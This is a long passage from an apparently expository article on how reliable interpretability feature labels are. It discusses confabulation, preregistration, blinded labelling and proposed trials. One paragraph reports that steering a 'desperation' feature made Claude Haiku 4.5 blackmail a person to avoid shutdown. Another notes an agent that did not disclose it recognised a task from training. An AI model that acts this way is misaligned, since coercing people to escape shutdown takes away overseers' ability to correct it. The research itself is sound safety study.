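|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Examples and later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Guessing would rank the right feature third out of five on average. Opus ranked it about 2.8 on average using the examples alone, and about 2.4 using all three kinds of information. So the examples, which are the evidence researchers most often use for labels, barely helped Opus identify which feature would change the answer, and all three kinds together helped only modestly.

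The researchers chose features that looked alike, however, so the examples were bound to be a weak guide. The examples may work better for features picked at random. Ten groups is also a small sample, and the team presents the work as preliminary.

The distinction can matter for safety. The same researchers compared several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which the model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. The model normally refuses. Strengthening one of the features made it blackmail the person, but strengthening any of the others did not, although at least one of them had similar examples and promoted similar output. The feature that led to blackmail connects to features about acting on desperation, while the others connect to features about discussing it. Someone choosing which feature to monitor by the label "desperation" could easily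 have picked the wrong one.

Huang and colleagues raised the same problem three years earlier. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts like "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the values of certain neurons with the values they had for a different year, to see if the answer changed to match. On most tasks, neurons that GPT-4 had labelled with the relevant concept did about as well as random ones. Only neurons with labels about numbers did better.

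GPT-4's labels were a poor way to find the groups of neurons that affected the model's answer. The researchers never found a single neuron that could change the answer by itself, but when they selected neurons by measuring how closely each one's activity followed the relevant words, these had much stronger effects than the neurons selected by label.

Steering can also contradict a label. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in a small Qwen model. The feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer", meaning passages where the model points out that it is only an AI. Without steering, the model included such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the feature enough removed all the disclaimers, although the label suggests it should produce more. At about half that strength, the model sometimes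 wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead.

This failure is less serious than it sounds. The strongest steering was almost two thirds as large as the model's normal activity at that layer, which may take the model well outside the range where any label could apply. Most of the philosophical answers were not fully coherent, although the researchers found a cleaner change of voice in a second model. No other coherent switch appeared in a screen of 50 features in the Qwen model, but mainly because strong steering had already degraded the text.

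The combined effect of several features is even harder to guess from their labels. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed the disclaimer feature, a philosophy feature or a "wonder" feature alone, the Qwen model could still write a recipe for tomato soup. When they suppressed all three, the recipe kept its sentence structure but had placeholders instead of ingredients and steps, even though nothing in their labels suggests a connection to soup.

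Ronge and colleagues also found that steering at ordinary strengths can have effects that a feature's label wouldn't predict. When they steered Llama with a tennis feature, its stated favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and became tennis only when they doubled the strength. The effect of the coffee feature in layer 18 matched its label: steering changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

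What activates a feature and what it causes can also match more generally. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers edited images to give a driving model a reason to stop. The features that responded most to these edits also tended to change the car's braking in the expected way when the researchers strengthened them directly. A driving model has far fewer things to do than a language model, so what a feature detects may be a better guide to its effects.

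### Which feature the label picks out

A label may correctly describe when a feature responds and what it does without distinguishing that feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels. They gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features, and 82.1% of the 722 features shared their label with at least one other.

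McCann measures how much a reader still doesn't know about a feature's identity after reading its label. If *n* features share a label, picking out one of them takes log₂ *n* more bits of information, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Averaged over all *N* features, this gives

remaining uncertainty = sum over all labels of (*n* / *N*) × log₂ *n*

With these labels, the reader's uncertainty averages 2.85 bits, about the same as choosing between seven equally likely features. Identifying one feature among all 722 takes 9.5 bits.

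These figures probably overstate the problem for features in general. McCann notes that the experts had labelled many features from the same conceptual region of one model, and most of the most common labels concern grammar. Labels for a random sample of features would presumably repeat less often. However, the count treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels, although few readers could say how features with these labels would differ.

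A shared label can be true of every feature that has it. For example, a model might well need information about plurals in several layers, and each layer would then have its own plural feature. McCann accepts that some shared labels are harmless for this reason and may even reveal something about the model.

But a shared label becomes a problem when it is part of a longer explanation. "The model uses its plural-noun feature to choose the verb" seems to refer to one identifiable feature, but it could mean any of 101. Anthropic's two "green" features show how much the difference between features with the same label can matter.

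To detect the problem, McCann proposes a discrimination score. For a feature *f*, the researcher finds several other features that are often active on the same text. For each of these neighbours *g*, the researcher collects passages *t*⁺ that activate *f* but not *g*, and passages *t*⁻ that activate *g* but not *f*. A language model then reads the label of *f* and estimates how likely each passage is to activate the feature:

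discrimination score = share of pairs in which *t*⁺ gets a higher estimate than *t*⁻

Suppose *f* responds to plural nouns in algebra and *g* to plural nouns in cooking. The label "plural nouns" fits a passage about polynomials and one about onions equally well, so the language model's score will be about 0.5. With the label "plural nouns in algebra", the score should be close to 1. The usual scoring methods miss this difference because they test each label against one feature at a time.

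McCann has not yet tried the discrimination score on real labels, and estimates that with typical settings it would take about 32 times as many judgments as an ordinary score. An alternative that needs fewer judgments is to divide a label's ordinary score by the number of features that share it, but a label shared by 101 features would then have its score divided by 101 even if it were true. Labellers could also avoid the penalty by adding a meaningless detail to make each label unique. The discrimination score is harder to inflate this way, because an added detail raises it only if the detail separates the passages.

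Sometimes two features divide one concept so arbitrarily that no label could separate them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this "incoherent splitting" in *DECODE*. One feature might respond to some mathematical words and the other to the rest, with no pattern that anyone can describe. Each feature looks sensible alone, so an analyst has to compare the two to notice the split.

Five features in layer 18 of Llama have different labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each label, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases that fitted it especially well. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly, relative to its own maximum, for only two of the five lists, compared with an average of one from guessing. The features' responses mostly don't reflect the differences between their labels, perhaps because the labelling model described incidental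 differences between the features' top examples.

Giving many features the same label is weak evidence of confabulation. The experts in McCann's study wrote the same two words for 101 features, but those words may well have been true of every one. They also added notes to some features, such as "algebra contexts" or "not sure if spurious", so they had often seen the differences and left them out of the label.

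### Accounts that need no experiment

Haklay and colleagues built an agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, that provides the best evidence that an interpreter could produce an account without the data. The agent described the heads in six published circuits about as well as a simpler system that received all its results at once, and both came fairly close to the human experts. But when the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any results, it listed the types of head, many of their exact locations and what each type does. It had evidently learned the published findings in training. The agent never mentioned during its experiments that it recognised the task.

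Claude did not recognise the task about objects in boxes, but it often guessed an explanation broadly like the published one. So an explanation can be correct and come with a list of experiments even if the experiments contributed nothing to it. Human experts who know the famous circuits could presumably produce such explanations too.

To test whether the agent used its results, the researchers mixed the real measurements for the Mary-and-John circuit with shuffled ones, in proportions from zero to 100%, and measured how often the agent's descriptions still matched the experts'. The descriptions stayed about as accurate until the shuffled share passed 70%, and then became much worse. If Claude had only been reciting what it remembered, the descriptions should have stayed accurate at every proportion. Below 70%, either Claude was filling the gaps from memory or enough of the real pattern remained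 for it to find.

This is close to a direct test for confabulation, and it shows that the agent's correct descriptions depended on its results. But the researchers measured only whether the descriptions were right, and the agent had to finish with a hypothesis about every head. They don't report whether the agent became less confident when all its results were noise, or explained the noise just as fluently.

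## Preregistered hypotheses

An AI agent that already knows the published explanation of a circuit can list experiments that falsely appear to have led it to the answer. Researchers can also give a false impression by forming a hypothesis to fit their results and writing as if they had held it all along. Preregistration makes this harder because researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, planned analyses and decision rules before they see the results, and afterwards report any departures from the plan.

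The social psychologist Norbert Kerr named the practice "harking", short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Preregistration is also meant to prevent fishing, or trying different analyses until one supports the hypothesis. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, explain that researchers change only the hypothesis when harking and only the experiment when fishing. An analyst would be fishing if they wanted to show that GPT-2 does a task in its late layers and tried published settings until the results supported that claim.

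Harking can succeed even with meaningless data, because an analyst who looks at the data first and can choose among enough hypotheses will probably find one that fits. Trying many settings and keeping the tidiest result can succeed for the same reason.

### Positive results in psychology

Psychologists had good reason to try preregistration. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe a project that repeated 100 published psychology studies. Only 36% of the replications gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original study, and the replications' effects were about half as large.

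The strictest form of preregistration is the registered report, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

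Researchers may also choose registered reports to test hypotheses they doubt or to repeat findings they distrust, and those hypotheses would fail more often in any publication format. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that less selective publication and fewer false positives explain part of the difference, but they do not present this as proven. O'Mahony (2023) wrote in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* that there had been relatively little evidence on whether registered reports reduce bias as intended.

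But the 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. If a typical study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only 80% of studies would succeed even if every hypothesis were true. To reach 96% honestly, nearly all the hypotheses researchers test would have to be true, and their studies would have to detect nearly every real effect. Part of the excess may come from counting partly supported hypotheses as successes, but selective reporting probably explains much of it.

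Ordinary preregistration, where journals still see the results before deciding whether to publish, has a weaker record. Psychologists matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies without preregistration, and found positive results in 69% of the preregistered studies and 68% of the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 compared with 116. This comparison counted results differently from the one with registered reports, but it suggests that a journal's promise to publish may matter more than preregistration alone.

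Nobody has a comparable figure for interpretability. AI journals and conferences don't require preregistration, according to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, and workshops on it at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021 attracted few papers. Mahale's preregistered study of GPT-2 circuits is an exception.

### Forecasts about a maze-solving network

Some researchers have recorded forecasts less formally. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, asked readers to predict, before publication, what the team he led had found in a maze-solving network. In training, the network earned a reward for steering a mouse to cheese that always lay near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

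The team had already finished its first experiments, so the questionnaire dated only the readers' forecasts. Team members had recorded their own predictions during the project, and Turner promised to post their answers later.

One reader gave an 80% probability that the network had a single goal, and another gave 0.5%. The team concluded that the network had several goals, each active in different situations.

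The readers predicted fairly well whether the team could stop the mouse from seeking cheese without making it much less likely to reach the corner. Three of them put the chance of reducing cheese-seeking by at least 90% at between 50% and 70%. The team measured how the network's activations changed when cheese was present, and subtracted that difference from the activations as the mouse moved through the maze. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork between cheese and corner fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and turning towards the corner became much more likely.

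Another question was whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of places in at least 75% of mazes by editing a small share of activations. One reader gave a 75% probability that this was impossible. The team found that changing a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, was often enough to redirect the mouse. But the method worked reliably only for places in the upper right, and the team had not counted how many mazes it worked in, so these results didn't settle the question as worded. Turner also admitted forgetting to record a prediction before trying the method, although it produced one of the team's most striking results.

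Some questions were about what the team would conclude, for example that one part of the network steered the mouse toward the cheese and another toward the corner. One reader answered "conclude what you want". The objection is fair, because a team that expects two parts could make the forecast come true without learning anything about the network. The team had expected to find at least these two goals, and despite recording predictions, it made the mistake at first of dismissing mazes where the mouse went elsewhere as exceptions.

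Turner's most distinctive prediction was that the mouse would be more likely to go for cheese that looked close, even after controlling for path length. The first analysis supported this. A more thorough analysis by Peli Grietzer, with Turner's help, found only weak evidence for it, but strong evidence that path length and the cheese's distance from the corner mattered. A fourth factor had seemed to have the opposite effect from the one the team expected, but this turned out to be a statistical artefact.

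The team also ran a test without saying in advance what result would count against its hypothesis. It thought 11 channels, each a grid of activations, affected the mouse only by carrying information about where the cheese was. If so, replacing their activity with activity from another maze should not change the mouse's behavior as long as the cheese was in the same place. The replacement changed the mouse's action probabilities by 0.88% on average, compared with 1.26% when the cheese was in a different place. Replacing 11 other channels changed the probabilities by 0.60% when the cheese was in the same place. Turner thought the numbers were a bit weaker than the hypothesis implied, but the team still called the results, especially the qualitative ones, "pretty good evidence". That may be right, but the judgment would be easier to trust if the team had set a threshold beforehand.

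### Forecasts about a research paper

On May 5, 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper predicted what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would contain. *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on the prediction-market site Manifold, lists the forecasts. The paper came out later that month, and Casper judged the outcomes:

| What the paper would do | Probability | Happened |
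|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether features look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Strengthen or weaken hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
| Demonstrate a useful type of task on a hand-picked case | 80% | Yes |
| Fix a harmful behaviour represented in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
| Fine-tune a model through its features better than standard methods do | 20% | No |
| Use an autoencoder to limit a model's unwanted abilities | 20% | No |
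| Detect unusual inputs or failures | 15% | No |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
| Fix a flaw not represented in the training data | 5% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits, not chosen to suit the features | 5% | No |

Everything that Casper considered more likely than not happened, and nothing else did. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

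Here *p* is the probability given to an event, and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Casper's forecasts score about 0.022.

Casper concluded that the paper had done worse than expected, because the probabilities add up to 3.74 and only three of the events happened. But if the events were independent, the number that happened would typically differ from 3.74 by about one, so three is not surprising. Casper also had to judge whether each event had happened. He counted the paper's experiments with safety-related features as a demonstration of a useful task, but not as fixing a harmful behaviour, because Anthropic had not shown that its method could compete with others.

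The forecasts were good, but they were about what researchers would publish, so they are almost no evidence about whether the paper's labels were right. They do support Casper's complaint that hand-picked demonstrations were more common than comparisons with other methods. The Manifold question was whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten goals by late May 2025, and it resolved to "no".

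### The debate in language research

Søgaard and colleagues present the arguments about preregistration in language research as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. Zeny supports preregistration and Socart is sceptical.

Socart argues that researchers often explore a model without a clear hypothesis. He cites a study of a multilingual version of BERT that found knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have foreseen everything that turned out to be interesting. Zeny replies that researchers need not preregister exploratory work if they label it as such, but Socart worries that supervisors would then steer students towards safer projects that confirm hypotheses.

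Analysts need to know something about a feature before they can sensibly register a label for it. They can explore freely on one set of text, register the label they arrive at, and then test it on another set.

A harder problem is that researchers can register a plan after secretly trying it. Socart imagines Hippocrates studying ten soldiers with brain injuries, looking at the results for two hypotheses, and registering only the one that worked. An interpretability researcher could do this more easily, because testing a label on a public model may take seconds and leave no trace. Zeny suggests registering before collecting new data. Similarly, an analyst could register a label and then choose the test passages at random. A label that passed the secret trial by luck would then probably fail. But readers still wouldn't know how many labels the analyst had dropped. If 95% of the registered labels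 passed, readers would learn little about how accurate the analyst's first guesses were. Analysts could avoid this by choosing features at random and registering a label for every one, including those they find confusing.

Socart also thinks preregistration is less necessary in language research because experiments are fast and other researchers can soon correct mistakes. This is partly true of interpretability. But fast experiments also make it easier to try many analyses and report only those that give the desired result, and corrections can be slow. The dispute over how small networks combine shuffles lasted about twenty months, even though the networks were easy to retrain.

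Socart also objects that people may defend a hypothesis more stubbornly once they have publicly committed to it, and that negative results are hard to establish in language research. A researcher can show that a technique helps by finding one setting where it does, but would have to try every setting to show that it never helps. The second objection is weaker for feature labels. "This feature responds to coffee" is a claim about one feature, so a single well-chosen test can count heavily against it.

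Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring preregistration only when mistakes would have serious consequences, as in legal or medical applications. By that standard, most labels in a feature catalogue wouldn't need preregistration, but a label that investigators use to explain a model's dangerous behaviour probably would.

### A sample entry for one label

Preregistering a label need not take long. Suppose an analyst reads 20 top-activating examples of a feature and thinks it responds to mentions of coffee. Ronge and colleagues found that a feature with a similar label also responded to "coffin", which suggests an obvious rival label. The analyst could register this entry:

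| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence so far | 20 top-activating examples, and no tests |
| Label | Mentions of coffee |
| Rival label | The letters "coff" |
| Test text | 100 passages that mention coffee without the letters "coff" (for example, "espresso"), and 100 with those letters but no coffee (for example, "coffin"), chosen at random after registration |
| What counts as active | At least 10% of the highest activation in the original 20 examples |
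| Prediction | Active in at least 80 of the coffee passages and at most 10 of the others |
| Drop the label if | Active in fewer than 50 of the coffee passages or more than 30 of the others |
| Any other result | Report the label as unconfirmed, and test any new wording on new text |
| Effect on the model's output | No claim |

The thresholds are strict enough that a feature that responds to 70% of all such coffee passages would meet the first part of the prediction only about 2% of the time, while one that responds to 90% would meet it more than 99% of the time. The analyst also can't make a failed label pass by changing what counts as active. Bricken and colleagues set no such threshold for their base64 label.

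The preregistration includes the rival label because a reader of Turner's questionnaire suggested recording what to expect if an assumption is false. The reader warned that people can explain away a wrong prediction while keeping the assumptions they are most attached to. If this feature detects the letters "coff", it should be active in most of the "coffin" passages and few of the "espresso" ones.

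A successful test would be good evidence for the label, but it wouldn't show that the original 20 examples had led the analyst to it. An analyst who already expected a coffee feature could register the same label after barely reading the examples, and the label could still pass every test. The date on the entry proves only that the analyst had the idea before the test, although it would make a confabulated explanation more convincing. To find out whether the idea came from the examples, someone would have to give the analyst different ones.

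## Blinded labelling

In blinded labelling, the person who names or rates a feature doesn't know something that could bias the result. The labeller has to see the evidence, but a colleague who does no labelling can keep most other information back:

| What the labeller doesn't know | Bias this reduces |
|---|---|
| Whether the network is trained or random | Searching harder for a theme when there ought to be one |
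| Whether the item is a feature or a neuron, or which method produced it | Being more generous to one's own method |
| Which hypothesis the study is testing | Counting borderline snippets as support |
| What other people wrote | Copying, or avoiding a dispute |
| What score an automated system gave | Drifting towards that score |

Blinding makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't stop people from seeing patterns. An analyst who finds a theme in any twenty snippets will find one just as often when blinded. It also doesn't remove the analyst's existing beliefs, so someone who is sure that every language model has a feature for Arabic will still look for it.

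### Anthropic's blinded rating

The best-known example is a 2023 rating exercise by Bricken and colleagues that compared features with neurons. The annotator, Adam Jermyn, was one of the paper's authors and didn't know which items were features and which were neurons. To avoid relying on the strongest examples, the team divided each item's range of activity, from zero to the maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

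For each item, Jermyn first formed an interpretation from the snippets and from the output tokens the item makes more likely. Jermyn then scored each interval against that interpretation:

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident are you in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the highlighted tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the promoted output tokens fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some output tokens don't fit, are their effects clearly separate from those of the tokens that do? | 0–1 |
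| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14 rather than 15 because the fourth question doesn't apply when all the output tokens fit. The median neuron scored 0, meaning there was no hypothesis for it, and the median feature interval scored 12. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, though it called this threshold very subjective.

The zeros are the more useful result for judging confabulation, because someone who could make up a story about anything would have made one up for the neurons too. If the blinding worked, Jermyn's interpretations depended heavily on the evidence.

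The blinding may not have worked completely. A neuron that responds to citations, Korean text and web requests looks different from a feature that responds only to Arabic, even if no one says which is which. The manuscript argues that neurons mix unrelated things, and Jermyn, one of its three main authors, might have given up sooner on anything that looked like a neuron.

The usual check on blinding is to ask the annotator to guess which items are features. Correct guesses would be hard to interpret here, because if features really are easier to understand, an honest annotator will notice this and guess well. It would help to collect the guesses after a quick glance, before the annotator has tried to interpret anything.

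The exercise also can't show whether anyone else would have reached the same interpretations. Jermyn had written the rubric with a colleague, and up to six of the 14 points depend on how confident and specific the interpretation is. A less confident second annotator could have agreed with every interpretation and still given lower scores. Because one interpretation covers all of an item's intervals, the 412 scores contain less information than 412 independent scores would.

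Claude's explanations also worked better for features than for neurons, so the evidence for a difference between them doesn't depend on Jermyn alone. But nobody compared Jermyn's interpretations with another person's, so the exercise supports the claim that features are easier to interpret than neurons much better than it supports any particular interpretation.

### Outside raters and second opinions

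*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) is a later study of image networks. The researchers mixed features and neurons from each layer of a network, 640 items per layer, and rated them without knowing which was which. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each item was interpretable and briefly explained each answer. To reduce any bias from their own familiarity with the field, they also asked 16 non-experts with no stake in the answer. Both groups found features more interpretable than neurons in every layer.

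This largely resolves the worry that only insiders see the difference. It is weaker evidence about the labels, since "yes" only means that a rater thought the item made sense. The researchers then described about 6,600 features in three networks and refined the descriptions by repeatedly checking each other's work. Cross-checking probably removed some errors, but it means we can't tell how often two people would have written the same description independently.

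Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, measured this kind of agreement. They built an AI agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders then reviewed 40 features, without seeing the system's scores or each other's answers. They sorted each feature by its connection:

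- Equivalent: the two sides share a meaning. One feature responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone".
- Shift: the meanings differ but are related. One feature responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai".
- Break: nothing supports a connection. One feature responds to "progress" and promotes British words such as "whilst".

The two researchers chose the same category for 70% of the features. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa takes into account:

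*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here it was 0.576, which implies that the two labellers would agree by chance about 29% of the time. If they had used the three categories in the same proportions, that figure would be at least a third. They must therefore have used them in different proportions, so at least part of their disagreement was about where one category ends and another begins.

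They agreed much more on how plausible the agent's account of each connection was. Their ratings on a five-point scale had a weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.841. But they were judging an account the agent had already written, and people can agree that a story is plausible without knowing whether it came from the evidence.

Connections like these are easy to invent. The agent found that one feature responds to the word "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". It explained that isolation evokes strongly negative feelings. This explanation may be true, but a resourceful reader could link "alone" to many other lists of words. Of the 215 features whose two sides the agent had described well, 63.7% were classed as shifts and only 7% as breaks. A useful control would pair the inputs of one feature with the outputs of another and count how often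 blinded raters still find a connection.

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, reported higher agreement with less blinding. GPT-4o suggested a category for each feature, such as "character names" or "negative behaviours". Two experts, who could see the suggestions, then chose categories independently. They agreed on 84.2% of the features (kappa = 0.79), and a third expert settled the rest.

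The experts couldn't see each other's answers, but both had seen GPT-4o's. If each had accepted its suggestion for a random 90% of features without looking at the evidence, both would have accepted it for 81% of them, which is nearly the agreement that the study reports. Kappa doesn't correct for this, because its estimate of chance agreement assumes that the two people have no common source to copy from. The experts may well have checked every suggestion carefully, but we can't tell from the agreement figure.

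We also can't conclude that the suggestions raised kappa from 0.576 to 0.79. The two studies used different features and categories, and deciding whether a feature tracks characters' names is probably easier than deciding whether tourism and Malibu mean the same thing. Researchers could measure the effect by having the experts label half of the features before seeing the suggestions.

GPT-4o, the assistant Mai and colleagues chose, was itself one of the language models they found to infer connections that the evidence doesn't support. When asked whether pairs of ambiguous events were connected, it gave an average rating of 5.21 on a scale where 4 meant "uncertain" and 7 meant "a great deal".

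### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two blinded analysts can work independently, agree perfectly and both be wrong. If a feature detects the letters "coff" and all its top examples are about coffee, both will write "coffee". Adding more analysts won't help, because they will all read the same examples. Shared beliefs can also lead people to the same wrong answer, as when clinicians and students agreed that unusual eyes in a drawing indicated suspiciousness.

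People can also agree on a word without meaning the same thing by it. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) surveyed 16 people about two features of an image network. Most of them identified "branches" for one and "water" for the other. They then predicted how strongly the features would respond to different parts of new images. The correlation between predicted and real responses averaged 0.51 for "branches" and 0.63 for "water", but for "water" it varied greatly between people, with a standard deviation of 0.31.

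The feature was not active at all in six of the images. Only seven of the 16 people recognised all or nearly all of these six, and those seven had described the features in more detail. The study is small and covers only two features, but it shows how counting matching labels could miss large differences in what people had understood.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues note in *Beyond Top Activations* that ratings from online crowds are noisy and usually cover only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. By choosing more informative inputs and combining the ratings statistically, they cut the cost of a reliable evaluation by a factor of about 40, which makes it affordable to test labels on weaker activity too. Combining ratings from more people reduces errors that differ from rater to rater, but not errors that most raters share.

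It is better to have blinded people make predictions that can be checked against the network. In the human evaluation for *SAEExplainer*, three annotators read a label and two texts, one that strongly activated the feature and one that didn't activate it at all, and chose the text they thought activated it. They didn't know which method had written the label, and they saw the features and texts in random order. If all three annotators misunderstand a feature in the same way, their score falls even though they agree more.

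Agreement still helps show where labels come from. If two people who can't communicate write the same unusual label, it must have come from something they share, which could be the snippets or a belief about what networks contain. Showing the same people different snippets is the way to tell which.

### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists have a similar problem when they already have expectations about a number they are measuring. They tend to look hard for mistakes when the result is surprising and to stop looking when it seems right. In a blind analysis, they hide the result from themselves until they have settled how to calculate it.

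The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab measured how fast muons, heavier relatives of electrons, wobble in a magnetic field. People outside the team set the experiment's clock slightly off its nominal rate and kept the exact setting secret. The team could do its whole analysis but couldn't tell whether the answer agreed with theory until it learned the setting in 2021.

Other physicists test analysts with fake data. In September 2010, a few members of the collaboration behind LIGO, which detects gravitational waves, secretly added an artificial signal to its data. Their colleagues knew this might happen. They found the signal, studied it for about six months and prepared a paper before they learned that it was fake.

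Those six months are one drawback of blinding. Another is that mistakes are harder to notice when the result is hidden. An analyst who gets an absurd answer will usually look for the bug that caused it, while a blinded analyst may not find the bug until after the result is out. Any correction then looks like an attempt to get a better answer. Blinding also restricts exploration, because people can't follow up on oddities they aren't allowed to see.

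Blinding is easier in some ways when the task is labelling features, because mixing real and fake sets of snippets takes minutes and nobody has to spend half a year on one feature. The restriction on exploration may be a bigger problem. Hiding which layer a feature is in and which later features it connects to protects the comparison, but it could make the labels worse. One compromise is to explore some features openly and keep others for blinded work.

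### A proposed trial with random snippets

LIGO's fake signal suggests a direct test of whether analysts confabulate. What follows is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

A colleague who does no labelling picks 100 features at random and collects 20 top-activating examples of each. The colleague then makes 100 more sets, each with 20 snippets drawn at random from the same text. In the real sets, the token that activated the feature is highlighted, so the colleague also highlights a token in each random snippet, choosing tokens about as common as those highlighted in the real sets. Otherwise an analyst could recognise the random sets from highlights on very common tokens, such as commas.

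Analysts receive all 200 sets in random order. They know that some sets are random but not how many. For each one, they write a label and say how confident they are, or answer that the snippets have no common theme. The result to look at is a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = *P*(confident label | real set) / *P*(confident label | random set)

Suppose an analyst gives confident labels to 90% of the real sets and 20% of the random ones. A confident label is then 4.5 times as likely when the set is real (0.9 / 0.2). Half of the sets are real, so a reader who learns only that the analyst was confident should raise the probability that the set is real from 50% to about 82%. The lack of a confident label is evidence that the set is random, because it is eight times as likely in that case (0.8 / 0.1).

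If the analyst confidently labels 90% of both kinds of set, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. The analyst's confidence is then no evidence that a set has a theme, although many of the labels for real sets could still be true.

The trial needs many random sets. If an analyst confidently labels 10 of 50 random sets, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%, which puts the ratio between about 2.7 and 8. With 40 of 200, the ratio's range narrows to about 3.4 to 6. The BERT study that compared neurons' top sentences with random ones was a small version of this trial, though it counted patterns rather than confident labels.

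Some random sets will have a theme by chance, and an analyst who reports it has read the snippets correctly. To identify these cases, another person could try to pick out the set's 20 snippets from a mixture with 20 others, using only the label. The theme was really there if they succeed, and the analyst probably imagined it if they don't.

Analysts who know that some sets are fake will also be more careful than usual, so the trial may underestimate how often they confidently label noise in their normal work. They could instead agree to receive a few fake sets at some point in the next year, much as the fingerprint examiners agreed to be tested.

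### A proposed trial with swapped examples

Another proposed trial adapts the choice blindness experiments to test whether analysts know where their labels came from. Analysts label 60 features in the ordinary way. A month later, each analyst sees their labels again, each above a set of examples described as the ones that led to it, and explains what in those examples suggested the label. For 20 of the labels, the examples belong to another feature.

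Suppose an analyst had written "apologies" after reading emails from a customer-service department. The page now shows snippets about refunds, none of which contains an apology. The analyst might respond in several ways:

| Response | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "These aren't the examples I saw" | The analyst remembers the evidence or notices the mismatch |
| "The emails kept saying sorry" | The analyst remembers the original examples but misses the swap |
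| "This should say 'refunds'" | The analyst reads the new examples correctly but doesn't realise that they are new |
| "The apologetic tone of the refund messages gave it away" | The analyst is confabulating, if the explanation is sincere |

The analyst wrote the label before seeing the refund messages, so the messages can't have informed it. The label may still be good, but the analyst made up the account of how the evidence led to it. Readers of a research paper have to take that kind of account on trust.

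The organisers should swap in examples that resemble the originals in subject and style, after checking with independent readers that the label doesn't fit them. Almost everyone would notice if the new snippets were in a different language, and if they came from another feature for apologies, the label would still fit and the swap would prove little.

Some analysts may notice a swap and say nothing, as some participants probably did in the choice blindness studies. A button on every page for reporting wrong examples would make it easier to object. The 40 unswapped labels would show how often analysts press it by mistake. The raters who sort the explanations should not know which examples were swapped, because knowing would make them quicker to conclude that an explanation was invented.

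Language models now write many feature labels, and researchers could run the random-snippet trial on these models with thousands of sets of snippets. The instructions would have to allow the answer "no common theme", because a model that must return a phrase will return one even for random snippets. The swap trial is harder to adapt because a model in a new session has no memory of the examples it labelled.

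## Tests that can prove a label wrong

The proposed trials would test the person or model that writes a label. Testing the label itself is easier. A researcher can use it to predict something about the network that the label's writer hasn't seen. If the prediction fails, the label is wrong or incomplete, wherever it came from.

### Scoring a label by its predictions

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compare several explanation scores. In the three most relevant here, a language model called the scorer reads a label and some text, without knowing where the feature was active:

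- Simulation: the scorer predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activity.
- Detection: the scorer decides which passages activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: the scorer reads passages in which some tokens are marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

Detection and fuzzing produce yes-or-no answers, which researchers can score with

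balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of other passages rejected)

If a test has 20 passages that activate a feature and five that don't, a scorer that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

The result also depends on which passages are in the test. Suppose a feature detects the letters "coff" and its label is "mentions of coffee":

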